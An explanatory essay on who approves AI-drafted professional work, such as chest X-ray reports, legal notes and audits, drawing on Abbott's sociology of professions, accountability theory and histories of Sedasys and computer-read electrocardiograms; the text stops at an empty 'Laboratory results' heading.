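# Who approves AI outputs as professions reorganize: licensed practitioners, technologists or vendors

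## What does it mean to approve an AI's work?

Approval, or sign-off, lets a piece of work take effect. A pharmacist can dispense a medicine once a doctor has signed the prescription, and a company can file audited accounts once an auditor has signed the opinion. Whoever approves must have the authority to refuse, because otherwise their signature shows little more than that the work reached them. In medicine, law, accounting and engineering, states reserve much of this authority for licensed practitioners, people whom the state or a professional body authorises to do certain work and can discipline for doing it badly.

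AI systems now draft diagnoses, contracts, audit tests and prescriptions. Someone has to decide when a draft becomes final, and licensed practitioners no longer have that role to themselves. Technologists or vendors may take it over. Technologists build, configure, validate or monitor AI systems and usually hold no licence in the field where the systems are used. Vendors are the companies that develop or sell the systems. Occupations have long fought over who controls work. The sociologist Andrew Abbott used the term "jurisdiction" for the link between a profession and the work it controls, and "settlement" for an arrangement that ends a contest over that work for a time.

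### Producing, reviewing, approving and answering

Suppose a 61-year-old smoker comes to a hospital with a cough and some weight loss and has a chest X-ray. An AI system writes a short report saying the image is normal. People would ordinarily ask who "checked" the report or who is "responsible" for it, but either word could mean several things. The AI produced the report. Someone may have reviewed it by comparing it with the image and with what the hospital knows about the patient. Someone approved it so that the doctor who ordered the X-ray could act on it. If the patient turns out to have lung cancer, someone will have to answer for the report by explaining why it went out and facing the consequences.

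Hospitals often have different people draft and approve a report. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a workflow in which junior doctors draft reports and senior doctors review and electronically sign them before they go to the wards and the patient. The AI system took over the drafting. It returned a draft in about three seconds, and the radiologist pasted it into the reporting software and edited it where necessary.

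Other vendors want the drafting step too. Aidoc is developing software that would write preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings, according to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, and the company release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces the same status for another drafting product. (The FDA is the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. A breakthrough designation speeds up its review of a product and does not itself permit sale.)

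The eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, a section of the US federal rules on electronic records for drug and device companies, requires a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". Most professional signatures don't state their meaning, and readers tend to assume they mean all four.

A professional can approve an AI's work after barely reviewing it. In Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), the AI specialist Rafael Patron describes a law firm partner who receives a research note that a trainee drafted with an AI tool. The note covers limitation, the deadline for bringing a claim. The partner confirms that the six cited authorities are real, finds the conclusion convincing and signs, without testing whether the cases fit the facts or whether the note missed a point that would have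 changed the advice. Patron thinks AI drafts invite this because they read as finished, while a junior's note usually shows where its writer was unsure, in a hedged sentence or a thin paragraph.

A rule that "a human must review the output" would not have caught the problem. In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law*, which covers research up to July 2026, Sun, Li and colleagues call for institutions to specify review "by role, trigger, and decision authority", meaning who reviews, what prompts the review and what the reviewer may decide. How much review is adequate is partly a legal question, which Utah's regulators faced when they let a company's AI renew prescriptions.

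People answer for work after it is done. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a professional association or an employer. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if the forum never imposes any. He also rejects openness as a substitute for accountability, because publishing information does not expose anyone to questions. By this definition, a vendor that posts its accuracy figures on a website has not answered for the smoker's report.

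The law firm Browne Jacobson notes in *AI in healthcare* that AI has no legal personality under the law of England and Wales, so a claimant there cannot sue it. Nor can a professional avoid responsibility by blaming the AI. Legal Futures reports that the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, warned in August 2026 that relying on an AI output would not be a suitable defence.

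### Approving one output or a whole system

In per-case approval, a doctor judges each report before it takes effect. In system-level approval, someone approves the system, its limits and its monitoring, and individual outputs then take effect without review. An AI system that works this way is autonomous. If the smoker's report went out this way, someone approved the rule that let it through, possibly months before the patient started coughing, but nobody approved that particular report.

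Checks can also come after an output has taken effect. An emergency doctor may act on a preliminary report at two in the morning and discharge the patient at three, before a radiologist signs the report at nine. The radiologist can still correct the record and call the patient back, but it is too late to prevent a wrong discharge.

Checking a sample of released reports helps few individual patients, but it shows whether the system still deserves its approval. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI has already reported as normal. Once radiologists stop reading those images, a hospital loses its usual audits of discrepancies between reports, and complaints are unlikely to replace them because people rarely report faults in medical devices. A hospital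 can also combine sampling with sign-off on each output. In a comment to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, the vendor Accurx describes clinicians signing every note that its AI scribe drafts, with a monthly audit of a random sample.

UK policy is turning system-level approval from a single decision into a continuing one. In September 2026 an independent commission gave its recommendations to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which had set it up. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the proposed scheme to learner drivers' L-plates. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, gain fuller authorisation by performing safely in real use, and be monitored for as long as it is in use. The government has accepted the recommendations, according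 to MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026).

### Who approves the smoker's X-ray?

The same normal report can reach the same doctor in at least three ways.

| Arrangement | Who reviews this report before release | Who approves | Who answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A radiologist signs each report | The radiologist | The radiologist | The radiologist, and the hospital as employer |
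| A hospital data team sets a threshold for unread reports | Nobody, if the software is confident enough | The data team, for all such reports at once | The hospital, though perhaps no particular person in it |
| The vendor's system issues reports under its own authorisation | Nobody | The vendor, within limits that a regulator accepted | Unsettled: the vendor, the hospital or both |

A radiologist who signs each report can see in the referral that the patient smokes and has lost weight, and can recommend a CT scan even though the X-ray looks clear. Nash and colleagues use a nearly identical patient to explain why a report may be inadequate even when the image is read correctly. UK radiation rules currently require a human operator to be the final signatory, so neither of the arrangements that leave reports unread would be lawful there.

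Suppose, though, that the hospital is in a country that allows unread reports. The software scores its confidence that an image is normal, and a team of technologists chooses the score above which the report goes out without a radiologist reading it. Lowering this threshold saves radiologists more time, but the software misses more disease. Researchers measure the trade-off by sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays that the software flags, and specificity, the share of normal X-rays that it clears. Nash and colleagues cite studies that tuned the threshold for autonomous reporting to reach a sensitivity above 99%, which left specificity between 28% and 67%.

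Some hospitals could let an AI report chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist reading them, while radiologists read the rest. If a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, 300 of them abnormal, an AI with 99% sensitivity would report three abnormal X-rays as normal, along with between 196 and 469 that are normal. A Dutch study found a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 60%, and at those rates the hospital would send out 24 abnormal X-rays unread. The person who sets the AI's threshold therefore decides in advance, for every future patient, how many missed abnormalities the hospital will accept to reduce radiologists' reading. This is a medical judgement as much as a technical one, and the person making it may have no medical licence.

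The data team cannot simply copy a figure from another hospital. The Dutch study is one of 11 in a review by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. The share of X-rays that software sorted without a radiologist ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, with a weighted average of 42.3%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the patients. The 15.0% is from a British hospital sample in which about 85% of the images were abnormal. The 99.8% is from over a million images in India, of which about 0.3% were abnormal, and the software missed a third of those. Vasilev and colleagues judge modern systems ready for clinical use, but only two of the 11 studies were prospective. Vasilev is also the first author of the larger one, which has the best results in the review.

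The data team also inherits the vendor's decision about what counts as "normal". The term has no standard definition. Some studies exclude every chronic change, while others have a category for minor findings that do not matter. The labels the vendor used during development therefore partly determine what the hospital's threshold means, and Nash and colleagues want manufacturers to disclose their criteria.

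In the vendor arrangement the company holds the authorisation and chooses the operating limits, and the hospital mostly supplies images. A regulator accepts the system for a stated use and never sees the smoker's report. The nearest real product is ChestLink. In Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, a 2022 announcement, the developer reported a European certificate for software that reports on X-rays with no abnormalities and involves no radiologist. (The certificate is a CE mark, which, as Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* explains, shows that a product complies with EU law.)

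In practice, ChestLink combines the vendor and data-team arrangements. According to Oxipit, the software first analyses the hospital's past X-rays, then runs in the background while radiologists report as usual. Staff from the company and the hospital examine the mismatches before the software begins to report alone.

Other parties shape the choice without signing anything. The employer decides how many radiologists to hire and how long each has per image, and a shortage makes unread reports attractive. Nash and colleagues put the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30%, with an estimated 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. A payer, such as a public health service or a health insurer, can decline to pay for a report that no doctor signed. The hospital's or doctor's liability insurer can exclude unread reports from coverage or charge more to cover them. A regulator can forbid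 an arrangement.

### Four tests of accountable oversight

A name on every report is no guarantee of oversight. Four questions are more informative:

1. Can the approver judge this case, with enough time and information?
2. Can the approver refuse?
3. Can a patient, a court or a regulator name the approver and ask for reasons?
4. Does the approver bear a consequence for error?

These four tests measure oversight, not accuracy. An autonomous system could fail all of them and still miss fewer tumours than tired radiologists do, and a patient might reasonably prefer the system.

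The questions about judging and refusing draw on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). They argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and fitting intentions. Control includes attention, so oversight fails if watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot rule out bad intentions, though motivating work might make good ones more likely.

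Outsiders can hardly inspect intentions, so none of the four questions covers them directly. The question about consequences is an imperfect substitute. Sterz and colleagues measure the effectiveness of human oversight by how well it reduces risk, and they treat accountability as a separate aim. The questions about naming and consequences are therefore based on Bovens.

A radiologist with the image, the referral and a few minutes can judge the smoker's case, but perhaps not when there is only an hour to clear a hundred drafts that look finished. The data team never sees the case, so it can't judge the output for this patient. It can still be competent to judge the system if it knows how the software performs on this hospital's patients and would notice a decline.

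To approve an AI's work, a person must also be able to refuse it, and the refusal must have an effect. Sterz and colleagues call a control that makes no difference a "pseudo-option", and give as examples a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the overseer's interventions by default. A radiologist has only a pseudo-option if the ward always acts on the draft report before the radiologist signs it. A data team may be formally free to raise its threshold but unable to do so because managers have already cut radiologist posts, assuming that half the reports will go out unread. The vendor can always withhold its product, but it loses revenue when it does.

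A signature identifies the radiologist, but a threshold can be traced to a person only if the hospital records who set it and why. The company responsible for a product can also change. AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports that Sectra now owns ChestLink, so questions about it go to a different company from the one that announced the certificate.

Consequences are the least settled of the four. A licensing body can revoke a radiologist's license. An employer can dismiss a technologist, who may then do the same job elsewhere. A vendor can be sued or lose contracts and its certificate. Nash and colleagues find no established framework for errors by AI. Vendors' instructions typically make the health professional responsible for every decision, which is hard to apply to a report that no professional read.

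People can also face consequences for errors they had no control over. In the same Healthcare Management article, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors, welcomed the UK commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for AI errors. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission wants contracts between manufacturers and hospitals to set out each side's risk controls, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden once a system is in use.

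## How do professions gain and lose control over work?

Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) explains how occupations gain and lose control of expert work by treating professions as competitors in one system. It compares professions in England, France and the United States over two centuries, whereas most sociologists had studied one profession at a time. Abbott defined professions as exclusive groups "applying somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases". Because each group wants its work to itself, one profession's gain is often another's loss. A new technology or law can change this division of work by creating tasks, abolishing them or splitting them up.

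Abbott had already tried the idea on lawyers in *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), which collected complaints about unqualified people doing legal work in England from 1870 to 1940 and in two American states from 1910 to 1950. It found that American lawyers competed mainly with corporations, and English lawyers mainly with the state. Neither rival was a profession, which makes the study relevant when the competitor is a software company.

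### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. A practitioner diagnoses by classifying the client's problem in the profession's own terms, and treats by acting on it, for example by drafting a will or filing a tax return. Inference is the reasoning a practitioner needs between the two when the diagnosis does not settle what to do.

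An AI system that labels the 61-year-old smoker's clear chest X-ray as normal has made a diagnosis of the image. Recommending a CT scan anyway, because of what the referral says, takes inference. A radiologist who approves the AI's draft without making that inference has approved only the easier part of the work.

A profession's hold on a task also depends on how much inference the task requires. Where a diagnosis leads straight to a standard treatment, professionals tend to delegate the work, as doctors do when nurses deliver routine care under their guidance. English solicitors had a monopoly on conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property, but by the twentieth century they had left it to managing clerks under what Abbott called "very loose supervision". There were about 75,000 of these clerks in 1939, roughly five for every solicitor.

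Delegation lets a profession claim more work than its members could do themselves, but it also teaches other people to do that work. When the English state began to take over legal business in the late nineteenth century, some managing clerks went to work for the state.

Approving AI drafts could become routine in the same way. If radiologists accept nearly every draft within seconds, their employer will eventually question whether approval requires a radiologist.

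### Abstract knowledge and protected markets

Abbott thought abstract knowledge distinguishes professions from other occupations, because it lets an occupation redefine its problems and take on new ones. He did not think licences or codes of ethics were enough, since beauticians have licences and estate agents have codes. Medicine, for example, redefined alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children as medical problems. Railway dispatchers were skilled at scheduling trains, but they never developed their knowledge into something that applied beyond the railways, and their occupation declined with the industry. Specialists in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, now control the kind of task that dispatchers used to do.

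Technologists have abstract knowledge too. A data scientist's ideas about error rates apply to X-rays, contracts and audits alike. Using them, an approver can ask whether a system's reports are wrong rarely enough, instead of whether each report is right. System-level approval depends on that question, and radiologists have no monopoly on answering it. But deciding what counts as an error in a chest X-ray report still takes medical knowledge.

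In *Professions Today* (2018), an article that revisits her 1977 book *The Rise of Professionalism*, Larson says that knowledge alone was never enough to secure control over work. The book described what she called the professional project, in which practitioners organise, make certified training the only way into the occupation, and use that requirement to secure a sheltered market with decent incomes and status. They have to persuade the state to guarantee this protection and the public that their services are better than the alternatives.

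Larson's comparison of doctors and engineers shows why she gave knowledge less weight than Abbott did. Mainstream doctors beat homeopaths in the nineteenth-century competition for patients without demonstrating better results. They had the advantage that their patients were individuals with no organisation of their own, and hospitals gave the doctors a common base. Engineers arguably had the stronger scientific claim at the time, but selling their services to large, powerful employers held back their efforts to control their own work.

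If Larson is right, vendors need the state's backing to win the authority to approve AI outputs, and doctors need it to keep that authority. Good accuracy figures or better judgement will not be enough on their own. A vendor that seeks a certificate for autonomous software is pursuing something like a professional project, with the certificate in place of the diploma. Technologists may find this harder because hospitals and law firms employ them, which puts them in a position closer to the engineers' than the doctors'.

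### Claims in public, in law and at work

Abbott wrote that occupations make their claims "in public media, in legal discourse, and in workplace negotiations". They ask the public to accept them as the right people for a task, and legislators and courts to give them exclusive rights to it. At work they negotiate over who actually does it. An occupation can succeed in one of these settings without succeeding in the others.

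Between 1937 and 1944, American lawyers reached national agreements with seven rival occupations, including debt collectors, estate agents and accountants, and they counted such agreements among their chief achievements. Abbott found that practitioners in the other occupations ignored the state-level agreements, and he concluded that the national ones had "little to do with workplace reality".

Professional boundaries blur at work because people learn from those they work beside, a process Abbott called workplace assimilation. A busy hospital may let an experienced technician do work officially reserved for doctors. Sako, Qian and Attolini (2022), in *Future of professional work*, note that radiologists once objected to X-ray technicians interpreting images, and that pathologists had a similar dispute with laboratory workers between the 1940s and the 1960s.

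The three audiences could give different answers about the smoker's report. The patient assumes that a doctor read the X-ray. The law requires the radiologist to sign the report. Ward staff acted on the AI's draft several hours before the radiologist saw it.

Journalism has a similar gap between responsibility and control. The EU's AI Act requires publishers to disclose that AI generated a text on a matter of public interest, but exempts them if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) applies Abbott's idea of jurisdiction to newsrooms and concludes that formal responsibility does not necessarily give editors effective control over the decisions that shape the news.

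Even a firm legal right to sign may give a profession little power. In many countries a licensed professional must sign construction documents, as Larson points out, yet architects have never dominated building work. In some places they share this right with other licensed trades, such as surveyors in Italy.

### Six settlements

Abbott described six kinds of settlement. He developed them for human occupations, so the last two columns below extend his scheme to AI.

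| Settlement | Who controls the work | Who would approve an AI's output | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full jurisdiction | One profession | A licensed practitioner, case by case | A radiologist edits and signs every AI-drafted X-ray report. |
| Subordination | A profession directs a lower-status group | The practitioner on paper, often the subordinate in practice | A paralegal checks an AI-drafted lease and a solicitor signs it. |
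| Intellectual control | A profession controls the knowledge, and others do the work | Other people, using the profession's standards | Radiologists define a "normal" X-ray, and a data team decides which AI reports go out unread. |
| Division of labour | Two occupations of similar standing split the task | Each approves its own part | An accountant approves the figures in an AI-drafted tax plan, and a lawyer approves the legal argument. |
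| Advisory role | One profession, with advice from another | The profession in control, since the adviser cannot refuse | A data scientist warns that the software does badly on children's X-rays, and the doctor decides whether to sign. |
| Division by client | Different occupations serve different clients | It depends on the client | A private patient gets a radiologist's signature, and a patient at a crowded public clinic gets an unread report. |

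Lawyers and accountants divided tax work between them. The clergy took an advisory role towards psychiatry. English medicine was once divided by client, with physicians treating the upper class, surgeons the middle class and apothecaries the lower classes.

Full jurisdiction does best on the four tests of accountable oversight, as long as the practitioner has time to look at the case. Under subordination, the person who signs may not be the person who made the judgment. In conveyancing, the solicitor could be named and punished, but only the clerk or paralegal had read the document.

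Intellectual control appeals to a profession that is short of staff, because radiologists can set the standard without reading every image. But the data team then approves reports on patients whose cases no radiologist has considered. Over time, radiologists who stop reading normal X-rays may also become worse at describing what a normal X-ray looks like.

When two occupations divide the work, both can miss an error. Suppose an AI-drafted tax plan relies on the wrong date for the sale of a business. The accountant treats the date as a legal fact for the lawyer to check, and the lawyer treats it as a figure for the accountant to check, so both approve the plan with the wrong date.

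An adviser can object to an AI output but cannot refuse it. That is tolerable when a data scientist advises a doctor who has the final say. It is more worrying if a vendor's system issues the reports and doctors may only comment on them.

Division by client may be unfair to poorer patients, who might get reports that no doctor has approved. They might also get accurate reports sooner than if they waited for a radiologist, so whether they are worse off depends on how good the software is.

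### Professional, market and managerial control

The sociologist Eliot Freidson described how a profession controls work it already has. In *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001), he contrasted professional control with the market, where customers decide, and with bureaucracy, where managers do. Under professional control, members of the occupation decide what the work is, how to do it and whether a colleague has done it well.

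In Freidson's terms, the market, a bureaucracy or the profession could control the approval of AI reports. Patients might choose a cheap report that no doctor has read. A hospital manager might decide to send out half of all X-ray reports without a doctor reading them. Or radiologists, through their professional body, might set the conditions under which a colleague may accept an AI draft. The distinction also applies to reports that a doctor signs. A licensed radiologist who signs drafts at a pace set by a manager is approving them under bureaucratic control.

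Larson doubts that profession and bureaucracy are opposites. Social workers, planners and librarians built their professions inside large organisations, and most professionals today are employees. Eriksen and Andreassen (2025), in *Professional Complexity and the Future Study of Professions*, also stress how much organisations and professionals depend on each other. They still find Freidson's contrast useful as an ideal type, a simplified model that makes it easier to see how real arrangements have changed.

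Mirko Noordegraaf, a Dutch professor of public management, argued in 2020 that professions were changing from a protective to a connective form. A protective profession guards its knowledge, and its members decide without interference. Connective professionals share expertise and decisions with clients, managers and other occupations, and their authority depends on those relationships. In *Protective and connective professionalism* (2021), he and Brock defended the idea, writing that quality "is secured in processes, and not by persons".

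Radiologists, technologists and the vendor's engineers all help keep a hospital's AI reports accurate. Sharing approval among them in the same way is risky, because everyone may take part in the process without anyone approving the report. Accountability, as Bovens describes it, requires an actor whom a forum can question.

The contrast between protective and connective professionalism has not held up well. Adams, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2020), in *From protective to connective professionalism*, questioned whether the two forms are alternatives, and Noordegraaf conceded that his first paper had been "quite binary". Brock, his co-author in 2021, tested the contrast by comparing five older articles on professions with five recent ones, and found that words such as "autonomy" had given way to words such as "relationship". He did not claim statistical significance, and the count is better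 evidence of how sociologists write than of how professionals work.

Research on English accounting and law firms helps show how the two forms combine. In *How Professional Actions Connect and Protect* (Faulconbridge, Henriksen and Seabrooke, 2021), Faulconbridge describes firms that let technologists into diagnosis and, to some extent, inference. AI software selected audit samples and reviewed documents, and technologists helped run it. Accountants and lawyers still interpreted the results and advised clients. He calls this "protective connectedness": the firms gave away some tasks to keep the ones they valued most.

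The lawyers in such a firm still approve the advice, but the software has already selected the documents they base it on. If it missed an important one, the partner who signs may not be able to tell. The arrangement also depended on the limits of AI at the time, and current systems can draft the interpretation and the advice as well. The 2026 article *Generative machine learning and professional work* restates Abbott's point that a profession's jurisdiction depends on its members' claim to the expertise needed for diagnosis, inference and treatment. Once software can produce a plausible version of all three, practitioners have to justify their role by how well they judge the draft.

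### Who is the rival?

Abbott described contests between groups of people. People with different interests make claims on behalf of an AI system, which does not itself lobby legislators, found a professional association or ask for a seat on a hospital's board.

Vendors are the professions' most obvious rivals, and regulators already treat them that way. MGM Law's *Curb Your AI* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's medical board sued a generative AI company in May 2026 for the unlawful practice of medicine. The company's platform let users create chatbot characters, some of which explicitly presented themselves as health-care professionals.

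Legislators can make the claim too. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill introduced in the US Congress, would let AI systems legally prescribe drugs if the FDA had authorised them and the state concerned agreed. Losing a licence cannot punish an AI, so someone would still have to decide who bears the consequences of a bad prescription.

Technologists have been slower to claim professional work. Sako and colleagues cite fieldwork in which data scientists did not contest jurisdiction because their occupation was still taking shape. They expect conflict to become more likely as data systems move from the back office into decisions about clients. Data scientists could then claim certain tasks, or present their skills as a complement to a lawyer's or an auditor's. A technologist who sets the threshold for which X-rays go unread by a radiologist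 has taken on part of the radiologist's work, even if they don't want to compete for it.

Clients can also take work away from a profession without giving it to another. In 1892 the president of the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body in England, complained that merchants in the City of London had all but abandoned the High Court. They were tired of its delays and costs and took their disputes to arbitrators they chose themselves. Abbott found little sign that lawyers fought back and cited the episode as an example of jurisdiction lost without visible conflict. Someone who asks a chatbot about a cough instead of seeing a doctor is doing much the same thing. Nobody approves the answer, and the medical profession may not notice the loss.

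Abbott's theory can account for all these rivals, since the lawyers he studied lost work to corporations, the state and their clients. It is less useful for predicting which rival will win. A vendor can sell a hospital a system and let the hospital's staff make the case for it, without having to persuade the public that the vendor is a profession.

### Who makes the choice?

Sako and colleagues make a different criticism, that Abbott presents settlements as the outcomes of turf wars and pays little attention to what professions want or choose. They suggest that a protective profession prefers to do new tasks itself or delegate them to subordinates, while a connective one prefers to divide the work or take advice from equals. They tested this on job advertisements in Britain and the United States. On their account, the same AI system could have different approvers in two countries because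 the professions there responded to it differently.

But members of a profession can want different things, and a decision attributed to the profession may be one its senior members made. Larson says she was mistaken in her 1977 book to treat professions as united from the start, when their leaders had to create that unity. A law firm's partners may be glad to have AI do the trainees' work, while the trainees wonder how they will learn to judge that work.

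Employers often decide who controls professional work. Muzio and Kirkpatrick (2011), in *Professions and organizations*, observe that most professional work now takes place in organisations, some of them law and accounting firms with thousands of staff. *Organizational Powers* uses a study of walk-in medical clinics to examine how organisations contribute to a profession's loss of jurisdiction. The workplace negotiation Abbott describes is hardly between equals if one side employs the other. A hospital can buy the AI, decide who configures it and leave a radiologist's post vacant without asking the radiologists' professional body.

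Employment does not always weaken a profession, though. When American doctors moved into large hospitals, the profession as a whole kept its dominance, in Larson's judgement, partly because senior doctors became managers. She thinks medicine's position changed far more in England after the National Health Service began in 1948. The effect of employment therefore depends partly on who runs the organisation and what the law lets them change.

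## Who kept the final say when earlier machines took over expert tasks?

Computers have interpreted electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for decades, and physicians still confirm the readings. Many medical laboratories, by contrast, release routine results that no person has looked at. American mortgage lenders use software for decisions that loan officers and property appraisers used to make. Johnson & Johnson sold Sedasys, a machine that sedated patients without an anaesthetist at the bedside, but withdrew it about a year and a half after launch.

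### Sedasys and the anaesthetists

American doctors had two ways to sedate a patient for a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The gastroenterologist doing the examination could have a nurse give midazolam and an opioid, which often left the patient groggy for the rest of the day. An anaesthetist or a nurse with anaesthetic training could instead give propofol, which wears off quickly but can stop a patient's breathing if the dose is too high.

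Propofol's label warned that only people trained in general anaesthesia and not involved in the procedure should give the drug. In 2005 the American College of Gastroenterology petitioned the FDA to remove that warning, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) opposed the petition. The ASA's *FDA Upholds ASA Stance on Safe Use of Propofol* (2010) reports that the FDA rejected the petition in full. The agency thought the drug's risks justified the extra cost of an anaesthetist.

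The cost of anaesthesia staff for outpatient gastroenterology procedures was growing fast. According to RAND's *Use of Anesthesia Providers During Gastroenterology Procedures Has Increased Rapidly* (2012), anaesthetists or nurse anaesthetists attended about 14% of these procedures in 2003 and more than 30% in 2009. Payments to them rose from $400 million to $1.3 billion, and $1.1 billion of the 2009 total was for low-risk patients who probably did not need them. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, the Johnson & Johnson company developing Sedasys, paid for the study.

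Sedasys pumped propofol into the patient while monitoring oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested alertness by prompting the patient to squeeze a handset. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the gastroenterologist's team chose a dose rate, and the software calculated the opening dose, capped the rate and enforced a delay between increases. If the patient stopped breathing or ran short of oxygen, the machine stopped the drug until a person restarted it. Clinicians could also press a button for a small extra dose, and did so in 77% of the main trial's Sedasys colonoscopies. During a breathing alarm, the machine warned them about the extra dose but did not block it.

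The gastroenterologist's team took over approval of propofol sedation from the anaesthetist. The machine could stop the steady flow of the drug, but it never gave more on its own.

In 2007, the trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight sites to Sedasys or to midazolam and an opioid given by a nurse. Among colonoscopy patients, 5% of the Sedasys group had a spell of low blood oxygen, compared with 15% of the other group, and the Sedasys group recovered in under three minutes rather than more than six. But 12 of the 496 Sedasys patients became more deeply sedated than intended at some point, compared with 5 of 504 in the other group. No Sedasys patient had a serious adverse event.

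An FDA advisory panel voted 8–2 in 2009 to recommend approving Sedasys with conditions, but the agency rejected the machine in 2010. The trial had no group sedated by anaesthetists, so it could not show whether Sedasys was as safe as the anaesthetists it might replace. Becker's ASC Review's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* reports that the FDA then asked for such a comparison, and that the company complained the agency had never raised it before.

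The anaesthetists' society spoke against Sedasys at the panel meeting and welcomed the FDA's rejection, according to Becker's ASC Review's *ASA Responds to FDA’s Rejection of Johnson & Johnson’s Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. Once approval looked likely, the profession pushed for restrictive guidelines instead, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015).

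The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 for healthy or mildly ill adults, on condition that users took special training and that an anaesthesia professional was on site for emergencies. The company had to write the on-site rule into its contracts with hospitals. The FDA could have lifted the rule based on two further studies. The rule would have stayed if there had been one confirmed failure by staff to respond to an alarm in the first study, of 866 patients, or two rescues by an anaesthetist in the second, of 7,430 patients. The FDA lists both studies as terminated.

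Four hospitals were using Sedasys by May 2015. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) followed 2,677 patients at one of them, Virginia Mason in Seattle. Two patients briefly needed a mask to help them breathe, and none was seriously harmed by sedation. Recovery took 31 minutes on average, compared with 46 for patients sedated with the older drugs a year earlier. The result is encouraging, but five of the researchers had consulted for the maker, and the study again did not compare Sedasys with anaesthetists.

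### Why hospitals did not buy it

Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per patient, while an anaesthesia provider cost between $600 and $2,000. AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys* explains that this difference often didn't sell the machine because of how insurers paid for the procedure. They typically paid the hospital and gastroenterologist one bundled fee, which included sedation equipment and drugs, while an anaesthetist who attended billed separately. A hospital that switched to Sedasys would have saved the insurer the anaesthetist's fee but paid for the machine's disposable parts out of its own bundled fee.

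Patients had little reason to press for the cheaper option either. In 2014, the year Sedasys went on sale, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, stopped charging patients a share of the anaesthesia bill at screening colonoscopies. Medicare reasoned that anaesthesia had become standard practice and that removing the charge might encourage more people to have the test (Liu, Mattke and Predmore, 2015, *Medicare Coverage of Anesthesia Services During Screening Colonoscopies*).

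Ethicon announced the withdrawal in March 2016, citing its investment priorities and denying that safety was a factor. Andrew Ross, who headed gastroenterology at Virginia Mason and had consulted for the maker, told AORN that the company had described the decision as purely economic.

Sedasys had problems besides payment. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California at first used it for every eligible colonoscopy patient, then only for people who were hard to sedate, because it took longer to set up and added costs. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* attributes Sedasys's failure to its design: the machine could lighten sedation automatically but not deepen it, its dosing was too slow for clinics with a rapid turnover, and the FDA had limited it to moderate sedation. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* lists the anaesthetists'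 opposition and the narrow range of procedures among the causes. Some clinics had also hoped to do without an anaesthetist, but the on-site rule prevented that.

### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram machine usually prints a suggested diagnosis with the recording. A doctor treating a patient with chest pain may act on it at once, and a cardiologist or another physician may confirm or correct it hours later. The reviewing physician's version becomes the final report. As with preliminary X-ray reports, approval can come too late to guide urgent treatment.

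The programs were good early on, though not as good as specialists. In a 1991 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Willems and colleagues tested nine programs and eight cardiologists on 1,220 cases with diagnoses established by other evidence. Median accuracy was about 70% for the programs and about 76% for the cardiologists, and the best programs came close to the best cardiologists.

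Confirmation does not catch every mistake. Bogun and colleagues (2004) studied patients whose recordings the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The label was wrong for 382 of 1,085 patients, and in 92 of those cases the doctor who had ordered the test did not correct it. Some of these patients received drugs they did not need. The software is now more than 20 years old, so the figures are better evidence of doctors' habit of accepting the label than of error rates today.

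Cardiologists had no need to oppose computers that drafted electrocardiogram readings, because physicians still collected the fee for approving them. Medicare pays separately for making the recording and for a physician's written interpretation, and a computer printout does not count as an interpretation. Congress stopped payment for many of these interpretations in 1992 and restored it two years later. American cardiology societies also advise that a physician review every computer interpretation.

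### Laboratory results

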